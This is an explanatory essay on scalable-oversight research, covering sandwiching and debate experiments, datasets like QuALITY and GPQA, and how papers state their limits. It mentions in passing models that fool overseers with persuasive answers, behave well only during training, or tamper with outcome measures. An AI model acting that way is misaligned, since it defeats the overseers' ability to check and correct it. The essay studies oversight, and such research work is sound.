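# Artificial capability gaps in sandwiching and debate experiments, and how papers state their limits

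## Why oversight experiments build a capability gap

Scalable oversight is a branch of AI safety research that studies how people can supervise AI systems that are better than they are at the task. Supervision here mostly means feedback during training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way to turn a raw language model into an assistant, people score or rank the model's answers, a second model learns to predict those judgments, and training then pushes the first model towards answers that the second scores highly. If people cannot tell a true answer from a false one, training rewards the model for sounding truthful. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) expected such failures to become harder to detect as models gain expertise and skill in argument.

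Scalable oversight first referred to the problem of training a system when the overseer has limited attention. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), the system learns mostly from an easily obtained approximation of what people want, and only occasionally from their considered judgement. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) focuses instead on the overseer's limited ability, defining scalable oversight as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform people on most of the skills a task requires. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) broadens the term to less capable systems overseeing more capable ones, so the overseer need not be a person. The literature usually calls this overseer the judge, meaning the weaker party, human or model, that must decide whether the stronger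 party's answer is right. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), no frontier laboratory has yet been documented using these methods in production, so the main evidence about them comes from theory and experiment.

Oversight methods are hard to test both on systems that exceed every expert and on systems that are worse than their supervisors. If a system is better than every doctor at diagnosis, nobody can mark the supervisor's work, because nobody knows which of the system's answers were right. The experimenters have no ground truth, meaning answers they know to be correct. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, expected this problem once models pass expert knowledge. If the system is worse than its supervisors, they can check its answers themselves and don't need a method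 to help them. Bowman and colleagues had this second problem in 2022, when they found that oversight techniques were often both unnecessary and cumbersome on the systems of the day.

Researchers create the capability gap artificially. They choose a task on which some party already beats the judge, but where another person or an answer key can still show who was right. The capability gap is the difference between what the stronger party and the unaided judge can do. Whatever the experimenters use to imitate the gap between a superhuman system and its overseers is a stand-in.

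An oversight experiment needs a judge who fails at the task without help, since otherwise help could not raise the judge's score. It also needs a more capable party that knows or can work out what the judge cannot. Finally, it needs a ground truth that the experimenters withhold from the judge, because overseers of superhuman systems will not be able to look up the answers.

When alignment researchers began planning such projects in 2021, they wrote down criteria that overlap with these and go a little further. They wanted a trustworthy measure of success, from experts or some other source, and a model able to outperform the people who supply its training feedback (the labellers). They also wanted headroom, meaning that ordinary training on the labellers' feedback should fall well short of what is possible. A strict version requires that a larger model do no better, or still fall far short.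 If a larger model closes the shortfall, the original model may just have been too weak, and the experiment reveals little about weak supervision. Finally, they wanted a natural and fairly simple method with a real chance of making the model better than its labellers.

In one worked example from that time, a model answers questions about a long document. The model can read the whole document, while each labeller sees only a snippet of roughly 200 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the questions require combining information from several places. Success is easy to measure because other people can read the whole document and judge whether the answer is right. An obvious method to try is to train one model to check whether a snippet supports an answer, a second to search the document for the snippet most likely to pass the first model's check, and a third to pick the answer with the best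 support.

The example does less well on the other criteria. The labellers are weaker than the model only because most of the page is hidden from them, which strains the analogy with people overseeing a system that knows more than anyone. It is also hard to choose questions of the right difficulty. If a single snippet settles the answer, oversight is too easy, and if it takes many, the models of 2021 might not have managed the task themselves. Headroom is doubtful too, since a larger model would probably do better whatever the labellers did. A snippet can also mislead when read on its own. Later debate experiments used much the same design and had several of the same difficulties.

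### Sandwiching, debate and two baselines

One example can show how the main protocols differ. Suppose a layperson must decide whether someone who takes the blood thinner warfarin can also take ibuprofen for a sore knee. The safe answer is no, because the combination raises the risk of serious bleeding, but the layperson does not know that. An AI system was trained on a great deal of medical research, but also on a great deal of outdated or wrong medical writing.

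Sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021, places the system between non-experts, who know less than it does, and experts, who know more. The laypeople might ask the warfarin question in several ways and trust an answer only if the system gives it consistently and for reasons that hold up. Under Bowman and colleagues' rules, they may not ask a doctor or open a medical textbook. Doctors take part only at the end, when they grade what the laypeople achieved. The textbook chapter *Weak-to-Strong (W2S)* describes the non-experts as stand-ins for a future version of humanity. Sandwiching specifies who takes part and who grades, but not the method of supervision, so an experimenter can use it to test debate.

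*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) introduced debate as a zero-sum game. Two equally capable agents each answer a question, then take turns making short statements, and a judge who has read the exchange picks a winner. The original rules let both agents give the same answer, but experiments usually assign them opposing answers, one of which is correct. In the warfarin case, the debater on the wrong side might say that ibuprofen barely moves the standard clotting test. Its opponent can reply that ibuprofen is still dangerous because it irritates the stomach lining and interferes with platelets, and the test detects neither effect. The layperson could not have come up with either point, but may well see that the reply defeats the claim. This example illustrates the general claim on which the proposal relies, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and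 colleagues treat that claim as an empirical question.

"AI Safety via Debate" uses the board game Go as an illustration. Nobody much weaker than AlphaZero, a superhuman game-playing program, can judge whether one of its moves is good. But a second copy of AlphaZero can respond with a countermove, and the two can keep playing until the game ends. A novice can then count the score.

They also gave a mathematical reason to think that a weak judge might be able to settle questions harder than those it could answer alone. Their argument replaces the human with an algorithm H that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. Alone, H can answer the questions in the complexity class P. If a single agent gives it a piece of evidence x, H can settle questions in NP, a class whose solutions are easy to check even where they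 are hard to find. If an opponent then replies with y, the first agent wins on question q when there is some x such that H(q, x, y) = 1 for every possible y, so that its opening survives every reply. Each further turn adds another "some" or "every" to this condition. When the number of turns may grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate reaches PSPACE, the class of all problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. The result assumes that both agents play optimally and that the judge applies H without error. Irving and colleagues call it an analogy, and experiments have to test, among other things, whether human judges behave anything like H.

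In consultancy, one expert, the consultant, argues for one answer without an opponent while the judge asks questions. The assigned answer is wrong half the time, so the layperson in our example might spend the whole session with a consultant who argues fluently for ibuprofen. Michael and colleagues introduced this baseline as a worst case of RLHF, in which the model has learned to persuade and the rater cannot tell when it is wrong. A judge who believes every consultant scores 50%, but a real assistant may be right far more often. For this reason, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, thought consultancy was probably a weak baseline for debate to beat. Consultancy does resemble everyday use, and *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) compares it to a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer.

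In direct answering, the judge gets no help. The layperson reads the question about warfarin and ibuprofen and picks yes or no. This baseline shows how much the judge already knew, and a protocol that cannot beat it has added nothing. It matters for model judges too, because their training data may include the question. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) measured prior knowledge differently in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, by asking each judge for an answer before the debate and again after it.

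### The QuALITY dataset

Medical questions illustrate the idea well but are awkward to use as a test, because most adults know something about common painkillers. Many debate experiments use fiction instead, because the events are invented and a judge who has not read the story has little to go on. The stories come in particular from QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long English texts. Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021), in *QuALITY*, originally built it to test whether language models could understand a long document as a whole. Of its 381 texts, 285 are stories from Project Gutenberg, most of them science fiction, and the rest are magazine articles and other non-fiction. The texts run from about 1,500 to 6,000 words and average 5,159 tokens, including punctuation marks, which later papers loosely give as "about 5,000 words".

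Pang and colleagues hired 22 writers, most of whom had degrees or professional experience in literature or teaching. Two writers read each text in full, and each wrote ten questions with four answer options. Two groups of annotators then answered the questions. In the speed test, five people per question read the question and its options, then pressed a button to reveal the text. They had 40 seconds to skim it or search it for keywords. The text then disappeared, and they had 5 more seconds to choose an answer. In the untimed test, three or five people read the whole text before answering, and said whether each question was clear and had a single best answer.

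A question entered the dataset if a majority agreed on one answer and a majority of the untimed readers found it answerable and unambiguous. Of 7,620 questions, 6,737 met both conditions. The HARD subset contains the 3,360 questions, just under half of the dataset, that most of the speed annotators got wrong, and writers earned a bonus for each question that qualified. When three new annotators read the texts without a time limit, their majority answer was right on 93.5% of a sample of questions and on 89.1% of the HARD questions in it.

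HARD questions are hard to answer in a hurry, but they don't necessarily require reading the whole story. Untimed readers said a HARD question needed a third of the text or more in only 26.1% of their ratings, compared with 21.7% for the easier half. In nearly a fifth of their ratings of HARD questions, they said a sentence or two was enough. If debaters can quote from the text, one well-chosen quotation might give away the answer to such a question, so Michael and colleagues dropped the questions that needed only a sentence or two. Both they and Khan and colleagues used only HARD questions that every untimed reader had answered correctly, and they cut the four options to two, the right answer and the most tempting wrong one.

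### Floor, ceiling and stand-ins

The floor is the judge's accuracy without help, and the ceiling is the accuracy reached with full expertise or full access to the information. Khan and colleagues measure the floor with a "naive judge", who sees only the question and the options, and the ceiling with an "expert judge", who also sees the text. A protocol has to raise the judge's accuracy within this range, and researchers can report the share of the range it closes as the "gap recovered".

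The floor and ceiling of a capability gap depend on the experiment as well as the dataset. Guessing yields 25% with four options and 50% with two, so the same story can have very different floors in two experiments. Experimenters often take the ceiling from earlier work. Bowman and colleagues gave people five minutes with each QuALITY story and no assistant, and compared their average accuracy of 48.6% with a 93.5% ceiling from Pang and colleagues. The 48.6% is the average for individuals working alone, whereas the 93.5% comes from the majority vote of three other people. The comparison still shows that help could raise accuracy substantially, but the exact size of the gap depends partly on whose answers the experimenters pooled.

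Experimenters create the capability gap in three main ways. They can recruit non-experts, who lack the knowledge the task requires. They can restrict the judge's access to a text, by hiding it or limiting the time to read it, while the stronger party has all of it. Researchers call this information asymmetry when only the debaters have the information. Or they can have a weaker language model judge a stronger one. Some experiments combine these methods. Carro and colleagues had the same debater, Claude Opus 4.5, argue before both non-expert people and a range of weaker models, and gave it no hidden text to draw on.

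## Non-experts supervising a model that experts can check

Recruiting non-experts is the most literal way to build a capability gap, because the overseers don't know the answer and researchers don't have to hide information from them. But the design also needs experts, who must take no part until they grade the result.

### Cotra's proposal

Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, proposed sandwiching as one way to work on what she called "narrowly superhuman" models. A model is narrowly superhuman if it is better than a particular group of people at a particular task, or could be with the right training. The group might be crowd workers or the users of a programming forum. For example, Cotra thought that GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, could plausibly give better health advice than strangers on Reddit or Facebook. It had been trained on a vast amount of writing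 about symptoms and remedies, though it could not match a good doctor.

OpenAI had trained GPT-3 to continue text, so by default it was likely to answer a description of an illness the way a random internet user might, rather than with the best advice it could give. Cotra asked how people who understand less about illness than the model does could get that advice, and how they could tell whether they had succeeded.

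Cotra wanted to test supervision on tasks such as giving advice or writing stories, where nobody can write down a formula for success. AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go by playing against itself, was better than any human player, but it was a poor test case because each game ends in a win or a loss, which made it easy to supervise. The closest existing work was a 2020 OpenAI project that used human ratings to train a model to summarise Reddit posts. The model's summaries were better than the posters' own, but the raters could still tell a good summary from a bad one, whereas sandwiching uses tasks where raters can't tell good answers from bad ones.

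In Cotra's version, experts first train a model on the task. For example, software engineers supply examples and feedback until it writes good short programs, and its performance becomes the target. People who can't code then try to reach the same target by some other process. She also suggested having people who know little about economics or physics supervise a model answering questions in those fields, and having people who speak only English or only French supervise translation between the two. She expected the non-experts to need help, perhaps from models that explain technical terms or summarise relevant papers, or from splitting a hard problem among many people. She ruled out making the model larger, because the aim was to draw out ability it already had.

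A sandwiching experiment cannot use the obvious method of training a language model on good medical advice, because no such collection of advice would exist for a system that surpassed every doctor. Soon after the proposal appeared, one critic argued that many readers would miss this point, and that the exercise was interesting only if the experts and all data from them stayed out of training entirely. Cotra endorsed the condition and said she should have stressed it more. The expert-trained model therefore serves only as a comparison. The condition also separates sandwiching from product development, since a company that wanted a good medical model would just hire doctors.

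### Objections and replies

The same critic gave an 80% chance that nobody would find a solution that carries over from one field to another without major conceptual progress first. Cotra answered that people had not yet put much effort into the problem, and that it could turn out to be anything from fairly easy to very hard. The critic thought ordinary business already provided plenty of evidence, because people there have faced very similar problems for centuries. When an owner who doesn't know the law needs a contract, her lawyer doesn't know exactly what she wants, and they usually produce a worse contract than an owner who knows contract law would. Product designers have the same trouble with programmers, and so do house buyers with well-meaning mortgage salesmen.

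The analogy may be too pessimistic in one respect. A non-expert can ask a language model the same question ten times without it remembering the earlier conversations, which a client can't do with her lawyer. Comparing the answers may expose a mistake that the non-expert could not have spotted in any one of them.

One commenter replied that the non-expert might only need more time. An owner who spent a year studying the relevant law might write as good a contract as the expert. Spending a year on each question is impractical, but a family of proposals called iterated amplification tries to get a similar effect by dividing the work among many copies of a person or model. Cotra gave the example of someone choosing where to buy a house. A buyer with unlimited time could inspect every neighbourhood in hundreds of cities. She could instead send many copies of herself to check one feature of one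 neighbourhood each, and have other copies combine the reports. The critic observed that this assumes the problem can be divided into parts. Cotra agreed, and specified that the problem to be divided is judging how good the AI's proposed action is.

One of the researchers who commented on Cotra's draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit known for its pessimism about AI alignment, saw two separate projects in it. The first was getting GPT-3 to use the medical knowledge it already had, which the researcher thought was mostly a matter of finding out what goes on inside the model. The second was sandwiching, which addressed how to use a system that is good enough at finding persuasive answers to fool the people in charge of it. The researcher thought sandwiching was a real test of this, because people who are hard to fool can check whether people who are easy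 to fool went wrong. Cotra thought there was room for both projects, and had emphasised the second because it was concrete and made progress easy to recognise.

The MIRI researcher also warned against assuming that a method which passed this test would keep working. It might have passed only because the model could not yet predict human psychology in detail, because the experimenters had not optimised its answers very hard, or because the test questions resembled the training questions. The researcher thought authors who claimed success should list the conditions in their experiment that might have been necessary for the result. Cotra was more hopeful. If a method worked across several fields and for people of different abilities, she saw no particular reason for it to fail when the model went from slightly worse than the best humans to slightly better. The two views are compatible for models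 slightly better than experts, but they differ greatly on what success in the laboratory implies about models far beyond experts.

A second MIRI researcher worried that people would spend their time on product engineering, and suggested asking them just to make GPT-3 answer honestly. Cotra feared that "honesty" would attract work on errors people can easily notice, when the interesting cases are the ones where the model knows better than its supervisor. The MIRI researcher thought this was a good point but still expected a lot of wasted engineering.

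It was also unclear whether GPT-3 had medical knowledge to extract. It might represent sound medicine separately from folklore and imitate whichever suited the prompt, or it might hold a jumble of medical statements with nothing to mark the true ones. In the second case, clever questioning by laypeople would not help. They would need an outside source of truth, which is not allowed in sandwiching. A failed experiment could then mean either that the supervision was poor or that the model had never been capable of the task. Cotra's expert-trained model helps distinguish these explanations, since it shows that the ability can be brought out with expert help.

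Sandwiching needs a field in which people broadly agree on who the experts are, which makes it hard to apply to moral questions. If crowd workers and professional ethicists disagree about abortion, it isn't clear that the ethicists should judge the answers. Cotra also conceded that her projects were not designed to catch a model that behaves well only during training.

### The first sandwiching experiment

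Nobody had tested the proposal when Bowman and colleagues began working on it in 2022. They described a full research programme with two loops. In the inner loop, non-experts work on a model until they are convinced that it does the task well, and experts then compare it with a model trained under their own careful supervision. In the outer loop, the researchers revise the method and start again. The goal is a method reliable enough for non-experts to succeed on the first attempt, without correction from experts.

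The experiment they ran was much simpler. It was meant to show that on some tasks people do badly alone and clearly better with a model's help, as sandwiching requires. The model was a dialogue assistant with 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network), which Anthropic had trained with RLHF to be helpful. People oversaw it just by talking to it.

One task used MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice questions drawn mostly from practice tests for school, university and professional exams. The other used QuALITY stories with the five-minute limit. Surge AI, a data-labelling company, supplied five participants for each task, who earned at least $20 an hour with no bonus for correct answers. Each participant answered 100 questions with the assistant and then a different 100 without it. Because the assisted questions came first, any benefit from practice would raise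 the unaided scores and make the assistant look less useful.

Participants saw the question next to a chat window. The assistant did not automatically receive the question, so they had to decide what to ask. They could reset the conversation, which wiped it from the model's memory but left it visible to them. On the QuALITY task, the software gave the assistant the whole story at the start. When the five minutes ran out, the software submitted whatever answer the participant had selected. Participants were not really non-experts on this task, since any of them could have read the story in half an hour, so only the MMLU task depended on missing knowledge.

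| Accuracy in the experiment by Bowman and colleagues | MMLU | QuALITY, 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone (average) | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Vote of four people, each working alone | 66.0% | 50.0% |
| Model, simple prompt | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model, best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| One person with the model (average) | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Vote of four people, each with the model | 78.0% | 86.0% |
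| Published estimate for experts | 90.0% | 93.5% |

The votes in the table give more weight to confident answers. In the best prompting method, the model wrote out its reasoning 20 times, and a second model trained on human preferences picked the version to use. The 90% for experts on MMLU is a guess at how a committee of specialists would do, whereas the ceiling for QuALITY was measured.

On both tasks, a person with the assistant did about ten points better than the assistant at its best, and much better than a person alone. The participants' notes partly explain why. On MMLU they learned to trust the assistant on facts and to distrust its arithmetic and its long chains of reasoning. Several asked for definitions before asking for an answer, so that a wrong answer would not bias them. Some turned each option into a separate true-or-false question and reset the conversation in between, to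 check whether the answers were consistent. They averaged two resets per MMLU question but hardly ever reset on QuALITY, where the most reliable strategy was to ask for a quotation and then look for it in the story.

The participants had the story in front of them, so they could look up a quotation in a few seconds and tell whether the assistant had made it up. On MMLU they were not allowed to search the web, so they had to rely on their own knowledge and on whether the assistant's claims were consistent with each other.

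The MMLU result is also a less clear example of weaker people supervising a stronger model. With a simple prompt, the model scored 57.2%, the same as the average participant. It scored higher only with better prompting, which on MMLU included five example questions with their correct answers. Bowman and colleagues noted that these examples give the model some expert help. Even then, four people voting without an assistant did just as well. It looks as if the participants and the model were about equally good and usually had different gaps in their knowledge, in which case pooling that knowledge would raise the score regardless of who supervised whom. On QuALITY, the model outscored unaided readers with either kind of prompt, and voting barely helped those readers.

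Using the assistant also made participants more confident, and on MMLU it made them overconfident. Their average confidence on MMLU rose from 54% to 80%, while their accuracy rose from 57.2% to 75.4%. On QuALITY, confidence rose from 38% to 75%, which was close to their accuracy with the assistant. When the combined vote reached the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right 88% of the time on QuALITY and 81% on MMLU. Participants sometimes believed false claims from the assistant because the claims sounded plausible and were hard to check. Such errors matter most for training, because a confident wrong label does more harm than an admitted guess.

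### Keeping the gap in place

The human results in the table come from four participants per task because Bowman and colleagues removed the fifth. One MMLU participant scored 84% without help, and one QuALITY participant scored 89%. Both beat the model's best result, so keeping them would probably have broken the assumption that the supervisors lack something the model can provide. The researchers could not entirely rule out cheating, but they concluded from their other dealings with the two that one was unusually good at trivia and the other at speed-reading.

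Including the two excluded contractors would have raised the unaided averages to about 63% on MMLU and 57% on QuALITY. Both figures are still below the model's best, so the exclusions don't fully explain the gap. But each of the two did better alone than the other four did with the assistant and pooled votes, although on a different set of questions. If one in five ordinary contractors can do this, "non-expert" describes the group loosely, and the size of the gap depends heavily on who signs up. The exclusions also leave it unknown whether an unreliable assistant would have made these two less accurate.

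The experiment relaxed Cotra's design in two ways. First, the model stayed fixed. Participants could talk to it but could not retrain it or look inside it, whereas in the original plan they would end up with a model that does the task properly by itself. Bowman and colleagues argued that success with a fixed model is nearly as informative, because the answers that people and the model produce together could later serve as training data. That seems right as long as the answers are good enough. A failure would be harder to interpret, since participants might have succeeded if they had been able to retrain the model or look inside it.

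The second relaxation replaced the experts with an answer key, which is much cheaper but limits the experiment to questions that have a key. Using a key also removes the comparison with a model trained by experts, so nobody knows how well this model could have done under the best available supervision. The expert figures in the table don't show this, because they measure how people perform.

In a further departure, the software showed participants the correct option after each answer. The researchers wanted people to learn which strategies worked and to try new ones. They doubted that the feedback taught anyone much about the subject matter, because the questions were so varied. The scores support this view, as accuracy rose by an average of only 0.7% from the first half of the assisted questions to the second, and three of the eight participants did not improve.

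Seeing the right answer a hundred times could teach participants the material. It also spares them from deciding when a method of questioning is good enough to rely on, which somebody supervising a system that nobody can check has to do. Under the strict condition that Cotra endorsed, each revealed answer also counts as a small piece of expert data that reaches the non-experts while they work. Bowman and colleagues listed the feedback among six reasons for not relying on their technique to oversee more capable systems.

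### GPQA and the disappearing experts

A participant who is good at trivia can close the gap on MMLU. Harder questions can prevent this. GPQA, a dataset that Rein and colleagues released in 2023, consists of multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. According to There's AI For That's benchmark listing, *GPQA Diamond*, specialists wrote the questions so that people outside the field would fail even with web search. The Diamond subset contains the hardest questions. According to Inside Job's *GPQA Diamond* (2026), it has 198 questions that both expert annotators answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong.

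This builds both outer layers of the sandwich, the experts and the non-experts, into the dataset. The two experts' agreement gives some assurance that the answer key is right, and the non-experts' failures show that ordinary effort is not enough. Experimenters don't need to remove strong participants afterwards, because the questions have already been filtered. Allowing web search also improves on the 2022 experiment. A real overseer would have the internet, and if ten minutes of searching closed the gap, experimenters would learn little about systems that know more than anyone has written down.

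The dataset guarantees that non-experts score below experts, but not that the model scores between them. Inside Job reports that PhD-level experts scored 69.7% on Diamond. These were presumably not the same annotators whose correct answers determined which questions were included. There's An AI For That lists self-reported scores of 93.2% for GPT-5.2 Pro by December 2025 and 94.4% for GPT-5.4 Pro in March 2026. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and Vellum, an AI software vendor whose summary draws on OpenAI's announcement, gives its score as 96.0%. None of these model scores is an independent measurement, but each is more than 20 points above the experts' score, so modest errors would not put the models below the experts.

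A model at that level spoils the design. A non-expert who copies its answers will get about 96% on the test, which leaves little room for any method of supervision to do better. The experts also can no longer reliably mark the model's answers. At 96% on 198 questions, the model disagrees with the key on about eight. Some of those may be errors in the key, but the experts who would have to investigate are, on average, much worse at such questions than the model.

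The answer key still works for most purposes. Experimenters can have a model argue for an answer they know is wrong and see whether a non-expert notices, as in debate and consultancy experiments. They can also use an older model whose ability does fall between that of non-experts and experts, though the result will then describe a system people no longer use. Moving to harder questions helps for a while, but perhaps not for long. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, claims 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems.

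Cotra considered this stage in 2021 and suggested assisting both experts and non-experts. If a model picked stocks better than any fund manager, researchers could train one version with feedback from fund managers and another with feedback from ordinary people, and let both groups use the best available tools. If the tools work, individual expertise should matter less and less, and the two versions should behave alike. Agreement would be encouraging, but it would not prove that either version was right, because the same flaw in the tools could mislead both groups. She also suggested using hindsight. After a year, anyone can see which stocks went up, so a model trained on those outcomes could serve as the reference that the experts no longer provide. She was wary of depending on outcomes to train very capable systems, which might learn to tamper with whatever people use to measure them.

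### Specifying software in 2026

Researchers can also keep a standard of success by choosing a task where success depends on what somebody wants. That person needs to know more than the model only about their own wishes. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (Zhou, Xi and colleagues, 2026) applied sandwiching to "vibe coding", in which people describe the software they want in ordinary language and an AI system writes it. A first request might be only "I want to build a recipe-sharing platform". The user often doesn't know what else a developer will need decided, and may not be able to tell from the finished code whether the system made those decisions well.

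Zhou and colleagues evaluated the product requirements document, a plan of what the software should do, because it is much easier to assess than a whole program. They collected information about real websites and had language models turn it into 37 detailed specifications, each serving as the hidden intention of an imaginary user. The score is the fraction of requirements in the hidden specification that the model's document satisfies.

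Zhou and colleagues' method first splits the project into a tree of smaller topics. At each topic, the system asks the user to choose between options or rank them, and the user can also reply that they don't care or don't know. The system records these preferences and revises the rest of the tree to fit them, so an early answer can change which questions come later. When it has covered every topic, a strong model writes the document. They compared this method with free-form dialogue and with coding tools that ask no questions.

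| Model writing the document | Coding tool, no questions | Free-form dialogue | Question tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.481 | 0.503 | 0.670 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.597 | 0.565 | 0.618 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.464 | 0.359 | 0.554 |

The question tree did best with all three models. The paper's headline improvement of 54% is the relative gain over free-form dialogue for Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 0.359 to 0.554. Free-form dialogue was an unusually weak comparison for Gemini, since Google's coding tool did better without asking any questions. The tree's gain over that tool is about 19%. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the tree scored only 0.021 higher than the coding tool. The GPT-5 result is the most convincing because the tree beats both alternatives by a wide margin.

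Language models played most of the human roles in these tests. The non-expert was DeepSeek-R1, a capable reasoning model told to act like a layperson, and the expert was Qwen3-235B, which checked the document against the list of requirements. Zhou and colleagues also hired one real non-expert, who worked through ten cases with GPT-5. The scores rose as that person answered more questions, as they had with the simulated user. One person and ten cases are enough to show that the system is usable, but not how much results would vary between users.

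The simulated user, DeepSeek-R1, also had the full hidden specification while it answered, and had to reveal it a little at a time. A real client usually starts with a vague idea and finds out what she wants along the way. The experiment therefore measures how well a series of easy questions extracts information that the supervisor already has. This is a real problem in software, and similar to the one between the business owner and her lawyer. It is quite different from the problem in the warfarin case, where the supervisor has to find out whether a claim about the world is true.

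Zhou and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train the model that asks the questions, the smaller Qwen3-30B-A3B. One version learned only from the simulated user's reactions, with a penalty whenever the user replied that it didn't care. Its average score rose from 0.527 to 0.536 with the supporting models used in training, and from 0.616 to 0.629 when GPT-5 replaced them. A second version was also rewarded for matching the hidden specification, and it reached 0.559 with the original supporting models and 0.659 with GPT-5. The second version gained more because its training used the expert's standard, which Cotra's condition rules out. The first version, which meets the condition, improved only slightly, and with the original supporting models its average on the three parts of the document left out of training fell from 0.500 to 0.487.

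## Judges who cannot read the whole text

Experimenters can't be sure how much the non-experts they recruit know. They have more control when the answer depends on a text that they can withhold from the judge, in whole or in part. The debater then needs no rare knowledge, and counts as an expert simply for having read a story that the judge has not.

### Ninety seconds with the story

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired 14 experienced writers to read stories from QuALITY and argue for one of two answers to each question. Each argument had at most 500 characters and came with one to three excerpts from the story as evidence. Half of the 2,944 released arguments defended a wrong answer. The writers earned a bonus whenever a judge picked their side, so they had a reason to be convincing even when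 defending a wrong answer.

The judges were 194 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. After reading the question, a worker had 90 seconds with the story and then 30 seconds to settle on an answer. The workers rotated through three conditions. In one, they saw only the story. In another, they also saw the excerpts that the two writers had picked, and could click on an excerpt to jump to its place in the story. The third condition added the arguments to the story and excerpts.

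Workers answered most accurately with the story and the excerpts, and least accurately with the story alone. Adding the arguments did not help. Workers who said in a later survey that they had read the excerpts were more accurate than those who hadn't. Reading the arguments made no significant difference, and a quarter of the workers said they mistrusted the arguments.

This result is narrower than the paper's title suggests. The writers also supplied the excerpts, so the workers did benefit from expert help. The writers' prose added nothing once the workers could see the excerpts. A hurried reader can use an excerpt to find the right page, check the surrounding lines and ignore the writer's comments.

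The time limit was also a crude way to create a capability gap. Workers with only the story took a median of 69 seconds, so most answered before the 90 seconds ran out. In pilot tests, limits of 60, 90 and 120 seconds produced almost the same accuracy. Workers earned 15 cents a question plus 40 cents for a right answer, and may not have wanted to read for longer. If so, their patience, which the experimenters could not control, limited them more than the time limit did.

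One weakness of the design was that the two writers never answered each other. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, therefore added a second round, in which new writers attacked the existing arguments and picked further excerpts. The researchers also chose their judges more carefully, keeping the best 16 of 32, and gave them five minutes per judgement. Judges could now abstain, which gave a higher expected score when they were less than 60% sure under one scoring rule, or less than 75% sure under a stricter one.

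| Answers after the second round | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient scoring, story and excerpts | 74.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% |
| Lenient scoring, arguments added | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% |
| Strict scoring, story and excerpts | 66.7% | 13.7% | 19.6% |
| Strict scoring, arguments added | 64.7% | 13.3% | 22.0% |

None of the differences between judges with and without arguments was statistically significant. Adding counter-arguments in a second round didn't help either. Under lenient scoring, judges who read the arguments were right 72.8% of the time after the first round and 72.2% after the second. Under strict scoring, their accuracy rose from 60.6% to 64.7%, but accuracy rose nearly as much for judges who saw only excerpts, from 63.3% to 66.7%.

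Poor writing doesn't seem to explain the failure, since a sample of the arguments averaged above 7 when the researchers graded them from 1 to 10. A likelier explanation is that little of the capability gap was left, because a judge who already knows where to look can often just read the answer. In the pilot, good judges needed a median of 117 seconds with the story after reading the excerpts and arguments, and in the main experiment judges had five minutes for everything. Bowman and colleagues used the same limit, but their readers had to find the relevant passage themselves.

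### Hiding the story

Michael and colleagues did not let judges read the story. Their 19 participants took turns debating and judging, and each judged only questions about stories they had not read. Twelve were undergraduates from New York University's debate team and six belonged to the research team. In 91% of debates, the judge initially gave each answer a 45% to 55% chance of being correct.

Because the judge could not see the story, a dishonest debater could invent one. The debaters could therefore include certified quotations, which the software highlighted to show the judge that they were word for word. Nothing else in a speech was verified. Each debater wrote an opening speech without seeing the other's, and then they took turns. The judge could question either debater between rounds.

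Quotations make the experiment possible, but they also undo it bit by bit. The only thing that separates the judge from the debaters is the text, and each quotation hands over some of it. A debate without limits could go on until the judge had read the whole story, at which point there would be no gap left to test. Michael and colleagues slowed this down in two ways. Each debater could quote at most 250 characters per round, so a round revealed no more than about 1.8% of an average story. They also charged the judge for every extra round, using the score

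S = log₂(p) − 0.05t

where p is the probability the judge finally gave to the correct answer and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. A judge who says 50% and stops immediately scores −1. One who asks for three more rounds and ends up 95% sure of the right answer scores about −0.2, while being 95% sure of the wrong answer after the same three rounds costs about −4.5. Revealing a whole story would take around 55 rounds and cost the judge about 2.7 points, when the most anyone can gain over a guess of 50% is 1 point.

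Debates between people lasted 2.7 rounds on average and revealed 3.5% of the story, or roughly 1,000 characters. That percentage probably understates how much of the gap the debaters closed, because they chose the lines that mattered most. If a question depends on two scenes, a judge who has read the key sentences from both may know nearly everything relevant.

The judges were paid by the hour regardless of their score, so the penalty affected only their place on a leaderboard. It may still have made them decide too quickly, though Michael and colleagues suspected that the effort of judging another round also discouraged them from continuing. In a quarter of the debates that judges got wrong, they had stopped after the first round, before either debater could answer the other.

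Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies (p = 0.04). If the two protocols worked equally well, a difference at least this large would turn up by chance about 4% of the time. The comparison was also imperfect because debates began in February 2023 and consultancies only in June, by which time some of the participants had changed. After adjusting for who was judging, the difference was still statistically significant, but barely (p = 0.049).

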